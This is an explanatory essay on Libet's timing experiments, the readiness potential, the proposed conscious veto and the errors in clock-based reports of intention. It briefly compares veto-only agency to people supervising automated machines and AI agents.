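# Libet's experiments, the conscious veto, and control by cancelling alone

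## Background: voluntary movement, brain recordings and the power to cancel

A voluntary movement is one that a person makes by choice, such as reaching for a cup, rather than a reflex or the result of a push. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes the common view that a person consciously intends to move and the brain then issues the command. The physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983) challenged that order in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, reporting that brain activity builds up before the time at which people say they intended to move. Libet proposed that conscious will does not start the movement but can still cancel it, a power popularly called "free won't". Researchers call the act of cancelling a veto.

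Libet's proposal concerns small hand movements, and the evidence for and against it comes mostly from brain and muscle recordings. The idea behind it also applies to the many people who now supervise automatic machines and have little to do except stop them. Their role is much like the one Libet gave to conscious will.

### Recording brain and muscle

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage on the scalp. An amplifier records the small differences in voltage between each scalp electrode and a reference electrode, for instance on the ear or nose. Hans Berger first described the method in 1929.

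*Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* explains that EEG picks up the slow voltage changes that arise in a neuron when it receives signals from others. These changes are weak (0.1 to 10 millivolts) but last 10 to 20 milliseconds, long enough to overlap and add up. The impulses that neurons send along their fibres are stronger (70 to 110 millivolts), but EEG does not pick them up because those of neighbouring cells hardly ever coincide, as each lasts only about 0.3 milliseconds. The slower changes add up best in pyramidal cells, which stand parallel to one another and at right angles to the brain's surface. Tens of thousands of these cells must work in step to produce a voltage on the scalp, according to *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation* (2022). EEG therefore tracks the timing of changes very closely but shows only roughly where in the brain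 they arise.

Electromyography (EMG) applies the same principle to muscle. When a nerve cell that supplies a muscle fires, an electrical impulse runs along each muscle fibre connected to it, and electrodes on the skin above the muscle pick up the sum of these impulses. *Analysis and Biophysics of Surface EMG for Physiotherapists and Kinesiologists* (2020) describes a random-looking signal that grows as more fibres become active. Researchers studying voluntary movement use EMG mainly to time it. They treat the first burst of EMG as movement onset and give earlier times a minus sign, so −400 ms means 400 milliseconds before the first muscle activity. Some experimenters use a button press as zero instead. The press comes a little later than the muscle activity, which makes the measured interval between intention and movement longer, as Triggiani and colleagues point out. This alone may explain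 differences of a few tens of milliseconds between two studies.

### Why the signal appears only in an average

Libet's argument centres on a brain signal called the readiness potential (RP), a slow negative shift in voltage before self-chosen movements. The RP is not visible in the EEG of a single movement. In *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) put it at about a tenth of the strength of the surrounding noise, which is all the other electrical activity that the electrodes pick up.

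Researchers get at it by time-locked averaging. They ask a person to make the same movement many times, cut out the stretch of EEG around each movement, line the stretches up on movement onset and average them point by point. The voltage around movement number *i* is then

x_i(t) = s(t) + n_i(t)

where s(t) is the part that recurs with every movement and n_i(t) is the noise. Averaging leaves s(t) as it was. The noise at any given moment is positive in some stretches and negative in others, so most of it cancels, and what is left after N movements has a typical size of σ/√N, where σ is the size of the noise in a single stretch. The ratio of signal to noise thus grows with the square root of the number of trials, as Boudewyn, Luck and colleagues (2017) note for signals of this kind in general.

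Because averaging reduces the noise only by the square root of the number of movements, the method needs many of them. If the signal is a tenth as large as the noise in a single recording, averaging 30 movements makes it about half as large as the remaining noise, 100 movements make the two equal, and 400 make the signal twice as large. This agrees reasonably well with Schurger and colleagues' report that researchers have needed more than 30 trials to reveal the RP and study its properties.

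Averaging removes noise only if the noise has no fixed relation to the movement. *Brain responses vary in duration* (2025) states this assumption for event-related recordings generally. If a person blinks every time she presses a key, the blink remains in the average. The formula also assumes that s(t) is the same on every trial, which the average cannot confirm. If the voltage jumped abruptly before each movement, but at a different moment each time, the average would still show a smooth, gradual slope. Whether the slope of the RP exists in single trials is part of a dispute over what the signal is.

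### The discovery of the readiness potential

Hans Helmut Kornhuber, a neurologist in Freiburg, and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke found the RP in 1964 and published the full study a year later. In *Readiness for Movement* (1990), their short history of the work, they recall their frustration with the "passive brain research" of the time. Physiologists mostly presented a flash or a sound and recorded the response. That approach suits averaging because the experimenter knows when each flash will come. Kornhuber and Deecke wanted to record what came before a spontaneous movement, and they could not know in advance when the movement would occur.

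They solved the problem by recording the EEG and EMG together on magnetic tape and playing the tape backwards. The start of each movement then triggered the averaging computer, and the signals from the seconds before the movement followed. Their recorder had no reverse playback. Deecke says in *Experiments Into Readiness for Action* that they took the reels off, turned them round and put them back on.

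The full paper, *Hirnpotentialänderungen bei Willkürbewegungen und passiven Bewegungen des Menschen* ("Changes in brain potentials with voluntary and passive movements in humans", 1965), covers 94 experiments with 12 healthy students. In each experiment a student pressed a key, squeezed a rubber ball, pulled a thread by bending the wrist, or pressed a key with the foot, between 100 and 500 times. For most of the experiments, Kornhuber and Deecke asked the students to move at irregular intervals, with pauses of more than 15 seconds. Deecke thinks the experiments succeeded because of this instruction, since a regular beat makes movements automatic.

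A slowly growing negative voltage preceded the movements. It began on average 1 to 1.5 seconds before the muscle became active and reached 10 to 15 microvolts (millionths of a volt). Recordings of 20 movements were sometimes enough to show a hint of it, but a usable curve often required more than 100. Kornhuber and Deecke named it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential.

Two controls made an artefact unlikely. In one, the computer averaged stretches of tape from random moments, which showed how large a wave chance and faulty electrodes could produce alone. In the other, the experimenter moved the student's hand by pulling on a cord. Brain voltages changed after these passive movements, much as they did after active ones, but Deecke reports no RP beforehand. The wave is therefore specific to movements that people make themselves. Kornhuber and Deecke also found that it was larger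 when a student was concentrating on the task and smaller when the student was tired or indifferent.

The name "readiness" reflects an interpretation. Kornhuber and Deecke took the wave as a sign that the brain was planning and preparing the movement, and for decades most researchers agreed. The recordings show only that, on average, a slow change in voltage comes before self-chosen movements.

### Time course and sources

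Researchers usually divide the RP into two parts. The early part, from about 1500 to 400 ms before movement, rises gently and equally over both halves of the brain. The late part, from about 400 ms before movement until movement begins, rises more steeply and is stronger over the side opposite the moving hand.

The early part seems to arise mainly in the supplementary motor area, on the inner face of each hemisphere just in front of the motor cortex, and in the pre-supplementary motor area, directly in front of that. The premotor cortex, on the outer surface, contributes shortly afterwards. The late part arises on the side opposite the hand, in the primary motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands towards the muscles. Shibasaki and Hallett (2006), in *What is the Bereitschaftspotential?*, give this sequence, although they put the start of the early part at about −2 seconds.

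Part of the evidence comes from patients with epilepsy whose doctors had placed electrodes directly on the surface of the brain. Scalp recordings alone could not have settled the matter, because voltage spreads through tissue before it reaches the scalp. The sequence holds best for simple movements such as a quick flick of the finger. Before people grasp an object, according to *The Way We Do the Things We Do* (2018), early activity appears in the parietal lobe, further back in the brain. Schurger and colleagues list findings of a similar build-up from single neurons and other recordings in monkeys, rodents, fish and crayfish.

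The start of the RP is less definite than these figures suggest. Kornhuber and Deecke found that it began anywhere from 0.4 to 4 seconds before movement in different experiments, with shorter lead times when movements followed each other quickly, while Triggiani and colleagues give −700 to −400 ms as a common range. In many studies, the voltage curve also looks more like an exponential than a straight line with a clear beginning. An exponential gets steadily flatter towards the past, so, as Schurger and colleagues observe, there is no principled reason to pick one moment as the onset. This uncertainty affects any argument that compares the start of the RP with the time of a conscious intention.

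### What to do, when to do it, and whether to do it at all

An action involves several decisions, and experiments on voluntary movement usually leave only some of them to the participant. The neuroscientist Marjan Jahanshahi distinguished an action's content, its timing, and the possibility of carrying it out or holding it back. Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard later developed this distinction into the "what, when, whether" model, which treats the three as partly independent, both as mental processes and as brain processes.

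To test the model, Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu (2017), in *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, pooled 15 brain-imaging studies that compared self-chosen actions with actions in response to a signal. The three decisions separated to some extent along the inner face of the frontal lobes. Choices about whether to act involved regions further forward, while choices about content and timing involved regions further back, with timing linked to the supplementary motor area. The evidence is thin. Only four of the studies dealt with "whether", and Zapparoli and colleagues call the literature barely sufficient for statistical inference. The separation reappeared in a much larger database, but in those experiments people responded to outside signals. Choosing for oneself seems to draw on the same regions that select and suppress actions generally, with little sign of a separate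 system for the will.

The distinction is useful even if the anatomy turns out differently, because it shows how narrow the classic experiments are. A student in Kornhuber and Deecke's laboratory could choose when to press a key, but the experimenters had told him what to do, and he had little choice about whether to do it because he had already agreed to press the key some hundreds of times. Deecke makes a related complaint about Libet's experiment, that the real planning and decision were over once the participants had consented to the instructions. A veto is a decision about whether to act. Someone who has only a veto can allow or cancel an action, but something else determines what the action is and when it happens.

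### Control, the feeling of control, and responsibility

The word "agency" covers three things that usually go together. The first is actual control, meaning that what the person decides makes a difference to what happens. The second is the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. The third is responsibility, which concerns whether others may fairly praise, blame or punish the person for what happened.

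Control, the feeling of control and responsibility do not always occur together. Someone who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing may feel that she has changed the lights when the button is not even connected. An experienced driver who signals a left turn without noticing has control but hardly any feeling of it, and Triggiani and colleagues observe that such automatic movements still count as voluntary. A night watchman who falls asleep on duty controls nothing while he sleeps, but his employer will hold him responsible for a burglary that happens in that time. Evidence about one of the three therefore needs further argument before it supports a conclusion about the others. A brain recording may show what happened before a movement, and a questionnaire may show how the movement felt, but whether the person should answer for it is partly a moral and legal matter.

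Much of the philosophical debate about responsibility concerns free will and determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that they cannot.

Libet's finding does not prove determinism, though it is sometimes taken to. A brain process that starts before a person is aware of it could be fully determined or partly random, and its timing does not show which. The finding bears on a different worry, that conscious intentions may come too late to affect what people do. Compatibilists who think freedom requires conscious intentions to have such an effect also have reason to take this worry seriously.

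### The question in its two forms

Someone has veto-only agency if they can cancel actions that something else starts but cannot start or shape those actions themselves. In Libet's version, the person's own brain starts the actions outside awareness, and it has the same history, habits and desires as the conscious mind that cancels them. In the other version, the actions are started by a machine, such as an autopilot or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in many steps by itself). Other people built the machine, and its aims may differ from those of the person who can cancel its actions. If a conscious mind can only cancel movements that the brain has started, is it in control of them? The same question applies to a person who can only cancel what a machine has started.

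## Libet's timing experiment and his veto proposal

If a conscious intention starts a movement, it should appear before the readiness potential (RP) or at the same time. The neurobiologist John Eccles had speculated that it did, and Libet decided to test this, according to Lavazza's *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016). Researchers could already record the RP, but it was hard to find out when a person first feels the intention to move, because nobody else can observe that moment. Libet writes in *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999) that timing it seemed impossible to him until he thought of having people read the time off a very fast clock.

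### Participants and task

Libet studied six right-handed college students in two groups of three. One student's RPs were too small for him to use much of her data, so the published results come from the other five. In his 1999 essay, he gives the number of participants as nine. After a day or two of training, each student came for six to eight half-day sessions, usually one a week.

The student lay back in a lounge chair, about two metres from a small round screen. A tone announced each trial, and the student had one to three seconds to relax, blink and look at the centre of the screen. A spot of light then began to circle the edge, clockwise from twelve o'clock. The student waited for one full revolution, then flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever he or she felt like it. Anyone who blinked had to let the spot go round once more before moving, so that the need to blink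 would not prompt the movement. Each series consisted of 40 such movements, and a computer averaged the recordings into a single readiness potential (RP).

Libet wanted the movements to be as free from outside influence as possible. He told the students to "let the urge to act appear on its own", without planning or concentrating on when to move. The second group followed this instruction from the beginning, and the first group only in the later sessions. A flick of the wrist has no meaning or consequence, so the students had no reason to prefer one moment to another. Libet considered it an ideal example of a free act for that reason. According to Schurger and colleagues, many philosophers disagree, arguing that few of the decisions people are responsible for resemble this task.

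### Timing an urge with a clock

The spot of light took 2.56 seconds to go round, about 25 times faster than the second hand of a watch. A scale around the screen divided the circle into 60 "seconds", each lasting 42.7 ms of real time. A few seconds after every movement, the student recalled where the spot had been when he or she first became aware of wanting to move, which gave the W time. Libet's team also described the experience as an "urge", an "intention" or a "decision", but the students mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge". The students had to report their earliest awareness of that specific urge and disregard any vaguer thought that they would move soon.

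The students used two methods of reporting in alternate sessions. In one, they simply read the position off the scale. In the other, the spot jumped to a new position at the end of the trial and stopped there, and the students said whether their urge had come before the spot would have been at that position, after it, or at the same time. The computer spread 40 stop positions over about 600 ms, 15 ms apart, and used them in random order. Libet then calculated the mean W time of the series as

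W = T − d × (P − ½)

where T is the latest stop position, d is the 15 ms step, and P is a score, with one point for every "urge first" and half a point for every "same time". The formula counts back from the latest stop position to the point where the answers change from "urge first" to "spot first". In one series the latest stop position was 200 ms after movement onset. The student answered "urge first" 19 times and "same time" 8 times, and Libet counted one missing answer as half a point. The score was therefore 23.5, and W came to 200 − 15 × 23 = −145 ms.

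Both methods gave W times in the same range, so difficulty reading the scale probably did not produce the result. But both relied on the student's memory of where the spot had been, so they would share any error in that memory.

W averaged −204 ms over 37 series. The mean was negative in every series, ranging from −54 to −422 ms. In separate series the students reported when they had actually moved, and these reports averaged −86 ms. They seemed to feel themselves moving before the muscle was active. Libet had not expected this and suggested that people become aware of the command leaving the brain, rather than of the movement itself. He found it more important that the wish to move came more than 100 ms before the feeling of moving, because this indicated that the students could tell the two apart.

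The order of the series also affected W, which averaged −191 ms when students timed their urges first and −240 ms when they timed their movements first. Libet thought this difference of about 50 ms was unimportant compared with the much longer interval between the RP and W. It matters more for his veto proposal, which leaves only 100 to 200 ms for a veto.

### The skin-stimulus control

Nobody can check the reported time of an urge against its actual time, so Libet had the students use the same clock to report when they felt a weak electrical pulse to the back of the right hand, whose timing he knew. The pulse came at an unpredictable moment during the second or third revolution of the spot, and the students made no movement. Their error was the reported time minus the actual time.

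On average, the students placed the pulse 47 ms before it happened, an error of −47 ms. Individual students differed widely. One had average errors between −120 and −217 ms in different sessions, while another reported the pulse too late every time, by between 45 and 135 ms. Libet treated the error as a measure of each person's bias and subtracted it from W. With rounded averages, the corrected W time is −200 − (−50) = −150 ms.

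The correction assumes that people make the same error in timing an urge as in timing a touch. A pulse to the skin begins sharply, but Triggiani and colleagues point out that thoughts and brain processes can last tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the "time" of an intention might be its start, its end or something in between.

The size of the correction also seems to depend on training. Before each of the first four experimental sessions, Libet's students practised on 25 pulses and learned the true times after every five. Triggiani and colleagues describe one of the few full replications, by Dominik and colleagues in 2018, which left out this training. Its participants placed the pulse 193 ms later than Libet's had, well after it occurred, and placed their urges 105 ms later. These figures put the reported W at about −100 ms. Subtracting the error would shift it to about −245 ms, further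 from the movement, whereas Libet's correction moved W closer. The figure of −150 ms is therefore less secure than its frequent use suggests, even setting aside the more general doubts about clock reports.

### Readiness potentials with and without preplanning

After each series Libet asked the students whether they had planned any of the movements. In 12 series they remembered some planning, typically a sense that they would move within the next second or so. The RP in these series began at −1025 ms on average. In 20 series they described all 40 movements as spontaneous, with urges that came "out of nowhere", and the RP began at −535 ms, which Libet usually rounds to −550. He called the earlier RPs type I and the later ones type II.

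In the five remaining series, which summaries of the experiment rarely mention, the movements were also spontaneous, but the main part of the wave began only at −270 ms, 87 ms before W. Libet had found these onsets by eye, and a second investigator checked them. He also used a more mechanical method, which defined onset as the moment after which 90 per cent of the area under the curve lay. By this method, the RPs in the five series began at −517 ms, 334 ms before W. These series support his conclusion strongly if onset is defined by the second method, but barely at all if it is defined by the first.

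The contrast between planned and spontaneous movements is also uncertain. In the 12 series with preplanning, students remembered planning only a minority of their movements, so the averaged wave combines planned and spontaneous ones. Schurger and colleagues cite a later study of a larger group that found the opposite pattern, with earlier onsets for spontaneous movements. Libet's main argument does not depend on the contrast, since it requires only that the RP begin before W in both cases.

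In Libet's data, the RP fairly consistently began before the reported urge. In 26 of the 36 series that he could check, none of the 40 reported urges came before the start of the averaged RP. In eight others, one to three did. But the order could reverse under some combinations of measures. In the first session of the student who reported pulses late, W was −225 ms and the corrected W −360 ms, while the RP began at −400 ms by eye and −295 ms by area. The urge therefore came first when the corrected W was compared with the RP onset measured by area.

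Libet could not compare the readiness potential (RP) with the urge on a single trial, because the RP shows up only when many trials are averaged. He considered whether a few unusually early RPs might have made the average start early even though most RPs began after W, the reported time of the urge. He thought this unlikely, because the averaged wave before spontaneous movements rose rather abruptly, and a few early RPs would have given it a longer, more gradual start.

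### The timeline

Rounded and placed on one scale, Libet's figures give the following sequence.

| Event | Time relative to movement onset | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RP begins, some movements preplanned | about −1000 ms | Average of 12 series |
| RP begins, all movements spontaneous | about −550 ms | Average of 20 series |
| W as reported | about −200 ms | Average of 37 series |
| W corrected for reporting bias | about −150 ms | −200 ms minus the error of −50 ms |
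| Last moment for a veto | about −50 ms | Libet's estimate of the time the final motor command needs |
| Movement onset | 0 ms | First muscle activity |

Before a spontaneous movement, the RP starts about 350 ms before the reported time of the urge (W), or about 400 ms before the corrected time. In series with some preplanning, the interval is about 800 ms. Planning changes the start of the RP far more than it changes W, which averaged −233 ms in series with planning and −192 ms in fully spontaneous ones.

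The correction for bias lengthens the interval between the RP and W by 50 ms, which strengthens the case that movements start unconsciously. But it shortens the time between W and the movement by the same amount, leaving less time for a veto.

### From the timeline to unconscious initiation

The timeline alone does not show that the brain starts movements unconsciously. Libet's argument for that conclusion has four premises:

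1. The start of the RP marks the brain's decision to move.
2. W marks the start of the conscious intention to move.
3. The RP starts before W.
4. A cause cannot come after its effect.

Therefore the conscious intention does not produce the decision, and the movement has an unconscious beginning.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are enough to show that the conscious intention does not cause the start of the RP, and Schurger and colleagues accept this part of Libet's reasoning. But the intention might still cause the movement, because an event that has earlier causes can itself be a cause. A friend's letter may lead someone to decide on a visit, and the decision still explains why she boards the train. Libet also needs premise 1 to conclude that the movement was already under way before the person intended it.

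Libet stated that premise carefully, writing in 1983 that the brain "decides" to start the act or, "at the least", prepares to start it. A person can prepare for an act without having decided on it, as when she puts her coat by the door because she might go out. If the RP reflects preparation of this kind, the decision could come later, perhaps at about the time of W. The veto proposal favours this weaker reading, since a movement that a person can still cancel is not yet settled when the RP begins. Triggiani and colleagues confirm that Libet did not think the RP made a movement inevitable.

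Libet also considered whether the decision might come later than the start of the RP. Brain activity might vary at random and commit the brain to a movement only when it reaches a threshold. If it reached the threshold at W, there would be no interval between the brain's commitment and W. Libet replied that something must begin to push the activity towards the threshold when the RP begins, so an unconscious process would still start the movement, but in two stages. The accumulator model later challenged this reply by explaining the averaged RP without such a push.

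Premise 2 depends on what the students were timing. The philosopher Alfred Mele, who co-wrote the paper by Triggiani and colleagues, distinguishes intending from wanting. Someone may want to go to two parties held at the same time in different cities. Once she forms an intention to go to one, the matter is settled and she can start making travel plans. A want contributes to forming an intention, while an intention functions to get itself carried out. An urge is closer to a want, and people often have urges that they intend not to act on. Since Libet's students reported "wanting" or an "urge", W may be the time of something that comes before an intention.

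An intention might also exist before the person is aware of it. Triggiani and colleagues therefore distinguish between when the intention starts in the brain, when the person becomes conscious of it, and the time the person reports. They take Libet to have placed the start at −550 ms, awareness at −150 ms and the reported time at −200 ms. On this reading, the person's own intention starts the movement, and the only surprise is that she learns of it late. Whether that threatens free will depends on whether an intention has to be conscious from the beginning to count as an exercise of control, a question that can't be answered from the recordings.

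Libet came to apply the result more broadly over time. In 1983 he and his colleagues wrote that conscious initiation remains possible when people deliberate first about whether to act or which action to choose. By 1999 he was separating all such deliberation from the final intention to "act now". He observed that a person can deliberate all day and never act, and that W was about −200 ms whether or not students had planned roughly when to move. He concluded that the same sequence might hold for voluntary acts in general, and compared this generalization to physicists' confidence that the charge of an electron measured in one apparatus is the same everywhere.

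The comparison is weak because electrons are alike, while a decision to change jobs differs from a flick of the wrist in the reasons, time and alternatives involved. Libet noted that other researchers had found RPs before people began to speak or write but had not asked when the wish to begin appeared. Schurger and colleagues think his earlier concession about deliberation helps the case for free will more than the veto does, because deliberation takes long enough that a few hundred milliseconds do not matter.

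### The time left for a veto

The 1983 paper already ends with the veto proposal, which Libet developed in papers of 1985 and 1999. The argument is again one of timing. The corrected W leaves 150 ms before the muscle becomes active. During the last 50 ms the primary motor cortex activates the nerve cells in the spinal cord that drive the muscle, and Libet believed that the rest of the cortex could no longer stop the movement in that time. This leaves

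150 ms − 50 ms = 100 ms

for a veto. Whether 100 ms is enough for a person to notice an urge, decide against it and stop is a separate question, which Libet's calculation does not address.

Libet also considered a stronger role for consciousness, in which a movement goes ahead only if conscious will triggers it. He rejected this because people complete habitual actions without any conscious wish that they can report. In his account, a movement therefore goes ahead unless something stops it. He wrote of unconscious initiatives "bubbling up" in the brain and of conscious will selecting which may proceed. Because he rejected the trigger, this selection can only mean cancelling some movements and leaving the others alone.

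As evidence that vetoes occur, Libet cited his students' reports that they sometimes felt an urge to move, suppressed it and waited for another. He added that everyone knows what it is like to hold back an impulse, such as the urge to shout an obscenity at a professor.

In the main experiment, Libet could not tell whether a readiness potential (RP) had preceded an urge that the subject suppressed. He used muscle activity to line up the brain recordings, and a suppressed urge produced none.

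### The prearranged veto experiment

Libet, Wright and Gleason (1983), in *Preparation- or intention-to-act, in relation to pre-event potentials recorded at the vertex*, avoided this problem by fixing the time of the movement in advance. Participants were to prepare to move when the clock reached an agreed position, but hold back shortly before it, so no movement followed. The agreed time could then serve as the zero point for averaging, since there was no muscle activity to mark it.

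Libet reported that participants vetoed the movement 100 to 200 ms before the agreed time. He took the large readiness potential (RP) that preceded the veto as a sign that they had been preparing to act. In most cases, the RP flattened or reversed about 150 to 250 ms before the agreed time. Libet thought the veto had interfered with the last stage of preparation.

Mele objects that the participants in the veto trials never intended to move, because they knew from the start of each trial that they would hold back. On his account, a person who plans not to move at the agreed time cannot also intend to move then. She can intend to get ready, to imagine moving, or to come close to moving and then stop, but none of these is an intention to move, so she had no such intention to veto.

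If Mele is right, the experiment also somewhat weakens the rest of Libet's theory, because a large RP appeared in people who had not decided to move. Libet could reply that they had decided to move, but that is hard to reconcile with their instructions. Otherwise, he has to accept that an RP can occur without a decision to move, so an RP before an ordinary movement does not show that the brain has already decided to make it. The RP might reflect getting ready, expecting to move, or thinking about the movement, any of which could happen without an intention to move.

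However, Libet's description of the result does not depend entirely on the word "intention". He claimed that the participants were preparing to act and that the preparation did not end in movement, which can both be true of someone who knew she would stop. If her preparation would have led to a movement had she done nothing further, she did cancel something, just as a driver who revs the engine at a red light still has to keep the car from moving. The flattening of the wave fits this interpretation, but the recordings do not distinguish it from a simpler one, in which the participants prepared only as far as the instructions required and then relaxed, with nothing left to cancel.

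Mele's objection does not apply to the urges that students suppressed in the main experiment, because nobody had told the students in advance to suppress them. But Libet had no brain recordings for those urges, and on Mele's distinction an urge is not yet an intention, so a student who let one pass may never have formed an intention to move. In the prearranged experiment, Libet did record brain activity, but the students did not choose whether to suppress the movement. None of their urges arrived without warning either, so the experiment could not show that people can stop a spontaneous movement in the 100 ms after they become aware of it. A better test would let people decide late in the trial whether to move, and later researchers designed such experiments.

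### Whether a veto begins unconsciously

Even if people can cancel a movement in the time available, unconscious brain activity may produce the decision to cancel. Conscious will would then have no more control over the veto than over the urge to move.

Libet's own earlier work made this problem more serious. From experiments with electrical brain stimulation, he had concluded that suitable brain activity must continue for up to about half a second before a person becomes conscious of anything. If a person becomes aware of deciding to veto at −100 ms, the activity for that decision would then have to start at about −600 ms. That is slightly before the RP for a spontaneous movement begins, and long before the person is aware of an urge to move that they could cancel.

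The psychologist Max Velmans had suggested that a veto with an unconscious origin could still be the person's own choice and an exercise of free will. Libet rejected this. He argued that people do not hold someone responsible for what he does unconsciously during an epileptic seizure, and he saw no reason to treat the unconscious processes of a healthy person differently. But a seizure bypasses a person's values and judgement altogether, while unconscious processes in a healthy person may well reflect them. Compatibilists in particular could accept Velmans's suggestion with little change to their view.

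Libet proposed that a conscious veto may need no unconscious preparation. He called it a control function, which differs from becoming aware of a wish. To reconcile this with the half-second rule, he distinguished awareness from its content. Awareness of the decision to veto might depend on earlier brain activity, perhaps the same activity that makes the person aware of the whole process of moving, but earlier activity need not determine what the person decides. He allowed that unconscious processes might supply the factors on which the decision rests, but the person could still consciously accept or reject what those processes produced.

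Libet gave two reasons for thinking that a conscious veto might arise without specific brain activity that precedes and determines it. No theory of mind and brain logically requires such activity for a conscious control function, and no experiment had shown that it always occurs. These points leave the possibility open but give no reason to believe it. They would also apply to consciously starting a movement, which Libet ruled out because he had recorded a readiness potential beforehand. He had no comparable recording of how a decision to veto arises, since the wave in the prearranged experiment came from preparing the movement. Lavazza objects that neural activity also precedes intentional inhibition, so a decision to hold back cannot be completely different in kind from a decision to act. How well the recordings support this objection depends on the experiments on people who hold back.

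The proposal also depends on a wider view of mind and brain that few neuroscientists share. Libet regarded determinism as unproven, and he thought the common experience of choosing freely was some evidence that conscious processes can control brain processes. He proposed an experiment to test whether a "conscious mental field" could influence nerve cells without a physical connection, but nobody had carried it out by the time of the 1999 essay. People could veto actions without such a field, but a veto that earlier brain activity does not determine may well require one.

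### Restraint and responsibility

Libet thought his theory agreed with traditional morality. Religious and ethical teaching commonly tells people to control themselves, and he noted that most of the Ten Commandments are orders not to do something. If unconscious processes produce urges and consciousness can only stop them, moral rules should apply to people's actions rather than their urges.

Libet applied his view to guilt, using the example of Jimmy Carter, the former US president, who had admitted to lustful urges and apparently felt sinful although he had not acted on them. Libet thought a religion that condemns such urges demands the physiologically impossible, because nobody can consciously prevent an urge from arising. Condemning urges would make virtually everyone a sinner, and Libet remarked that this could provide a physiological basis for the doctrine of original sin. He argued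 that people are responsible for their acts because they can consciously control whether an act takes place.

Libet's veto proposal covers prohibitions better than duties to act. A person can keep the commandment against stealing just by refraining, but she has to act to look after her parents or keep a promise. In Libet's scheme, the impulse to do these things has to arise unconsciously, and conscious will can contribute only by not cancelling it.

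The argument also fails for some movements in his own data. After each series, he asked the students whether they had been surprised by any movement they made without first feeling an urge. Three of the five said they had, usually in a few of the 40 trials. Libet welcomed the answer because it suggested that the students were not inventing urges to please him. But a student who feels no urge before moving has no opportunity to veto the movement. By the standard Libet applied to seizures, she would not be responsible for it, even though she chose when to move her hand and nothing was wrong with her brain.

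## When people become aware of an intention: clock reports and random probes

People can veto a movement only once they are aware they are about to make it. The time they have to veto it runs from that moment until the last point at which the movement can be stopped. Libet put awareness at −150 ms and the last chance to stop at −50 ms, which left 100 ms. If people actually become aware at −250 ms, they have 200 ms, and if they become aware at −70 ms, they have only 20 ms. The last chance to stop may also come earlier than Libet thought. Schurger and colleagues cite an estimate of about −200 ms, which would mean people can no longer stop by the time Libet's veto window opens.

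An error of 100 ms in the W time would barely weaken Libet's claim that movements begin unconsciously, because the readiness potential (RP) began about 350 ms before W. The same error could double the time available for a veto or eliminate it. The veto proposal therefore requires a much more accurate estimate of when people become aware of their intention than the rest of his theory does.

### Errors in reading the clock

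*Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) traces Libet's clock back to the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who used a moving pointer to study how people time sounds and other outside events. Astronomers had already found such judgements difficult. In 1796 David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, lost his job because his timings of stars crossing a line in the telescope did not match his supervisor's. Friedrich Bessel later showed that observers differ from one another consistently, whatever their training.

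Han and colleagues describe a clock report as a sum:

reported time = t + a + b

where t is the time of the event, a is the delay before the person becomes aware of it, and b is the combined effect of everything that distorts the reading of the clock. With a sound or a pulse to the skin, the experimenter knows t and can measure a + b. Libet's correction subtracts the a + b of a skin pulse from W. Even if a + b is the same for an intention, the result is t, the time when the intention arose. The time for a veto depends on t + a, when the person became aware of it.

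Attention can distort the reported time. Wundt argued that people report an event earlier if they are attending to that kind of event. A student who concentrates on the urge to move should therefore give an earlier W than one who concentrates on the dial. The spot's motion can also distort the report, because people tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was. This makes their reports too late, although other errors in reading the clock can make them too early.

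The clock's design also affects W. Han and colleagues describe experiments by Ivanof and colleagues in which W was closer to the keypress when the pointer moved faster or the dial had few markings. Neither change should have much effect on when a person becomes aware of an intention. Neighbouring lines on Libet's dial were 107 ms apart, about the length of his veto window.

An experiment by Miller and colleagues, also in Han's review, shows roughly how large the errors are. When people timed a sound, their average errors ranged from 40 ms too early to 33 ms too late, and one person's reports typically varied by about 111 ms from trial to trial. People also placed 10 to 15 per cent of their decisions to press a key after the keypress itself. Random variation of 111 ms matters little, because the mean of 40 trials would have a typical error of only 111/√40, or about 18 ms. But errors that push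 every report in the same direction remain in the mean, however many trials there are.

### The influence of events after the movement

Libet's students gave their reports a few seconds after moving, so anything that happened in between could have affected the reports. Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, tested this by giving people misleading information about when they had moved. In the first experiment, participants heard a beep 5 to 60 ms after their response. The later the beep came, the later they reported deciding. At every delay except 5 ms, the reported time fell after the muscle had become active. In the second experiment, participants watched their own hand on video, and delaying the picture by 120 ms made the reported time of their decision 44 ms later.

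A beep after the movement cannot change when someone decided to move. Banks and Isham conclude that people infer the time of their decision, partly from when they seem to have acted. However, participants may instead have noticed an intention before moving and later misremembered when it occurred. Delaying the video shifted their reports by only about a third of the delay, so they must have relied on something besides the sight of the hand, perhaps a memory of the intention or just the feeling of the hand moving.

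The two explanations have opposite consequences for the veto. If people notice an intention and later remember it as closer to the movement than it was, they have more time to cancel than their clock reports indicate. If they notice nothing beforehand and only work out afterwards that they must have decided, they never have a chance to cancel.

Clock reports seem to contain some information about when people decide. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues had participants judge the direction of moving dots and then set a clock to the moment they had decided. These times fitted a model in which people decide once they have gathered enough evidence, and the model also predicted how accurate the participants' judgements were. But someone choosing when to flick a finger has no such evidence to gather, and the moment of decision may be less distinct.

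In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) changed the feeling in the hand. The 78 participants held a hand and forearm in water at 10 °C for 20 seconds and then did Libet's task with the right hand. W averaged −76 ms after cold water on the right hand, −67 ms after cold water on the left, and −77 ms after warm water on the right. The results for W were about 17 times more probable if the water made no difference than if it did. Participants' waiting time before pressing the key did not change either.

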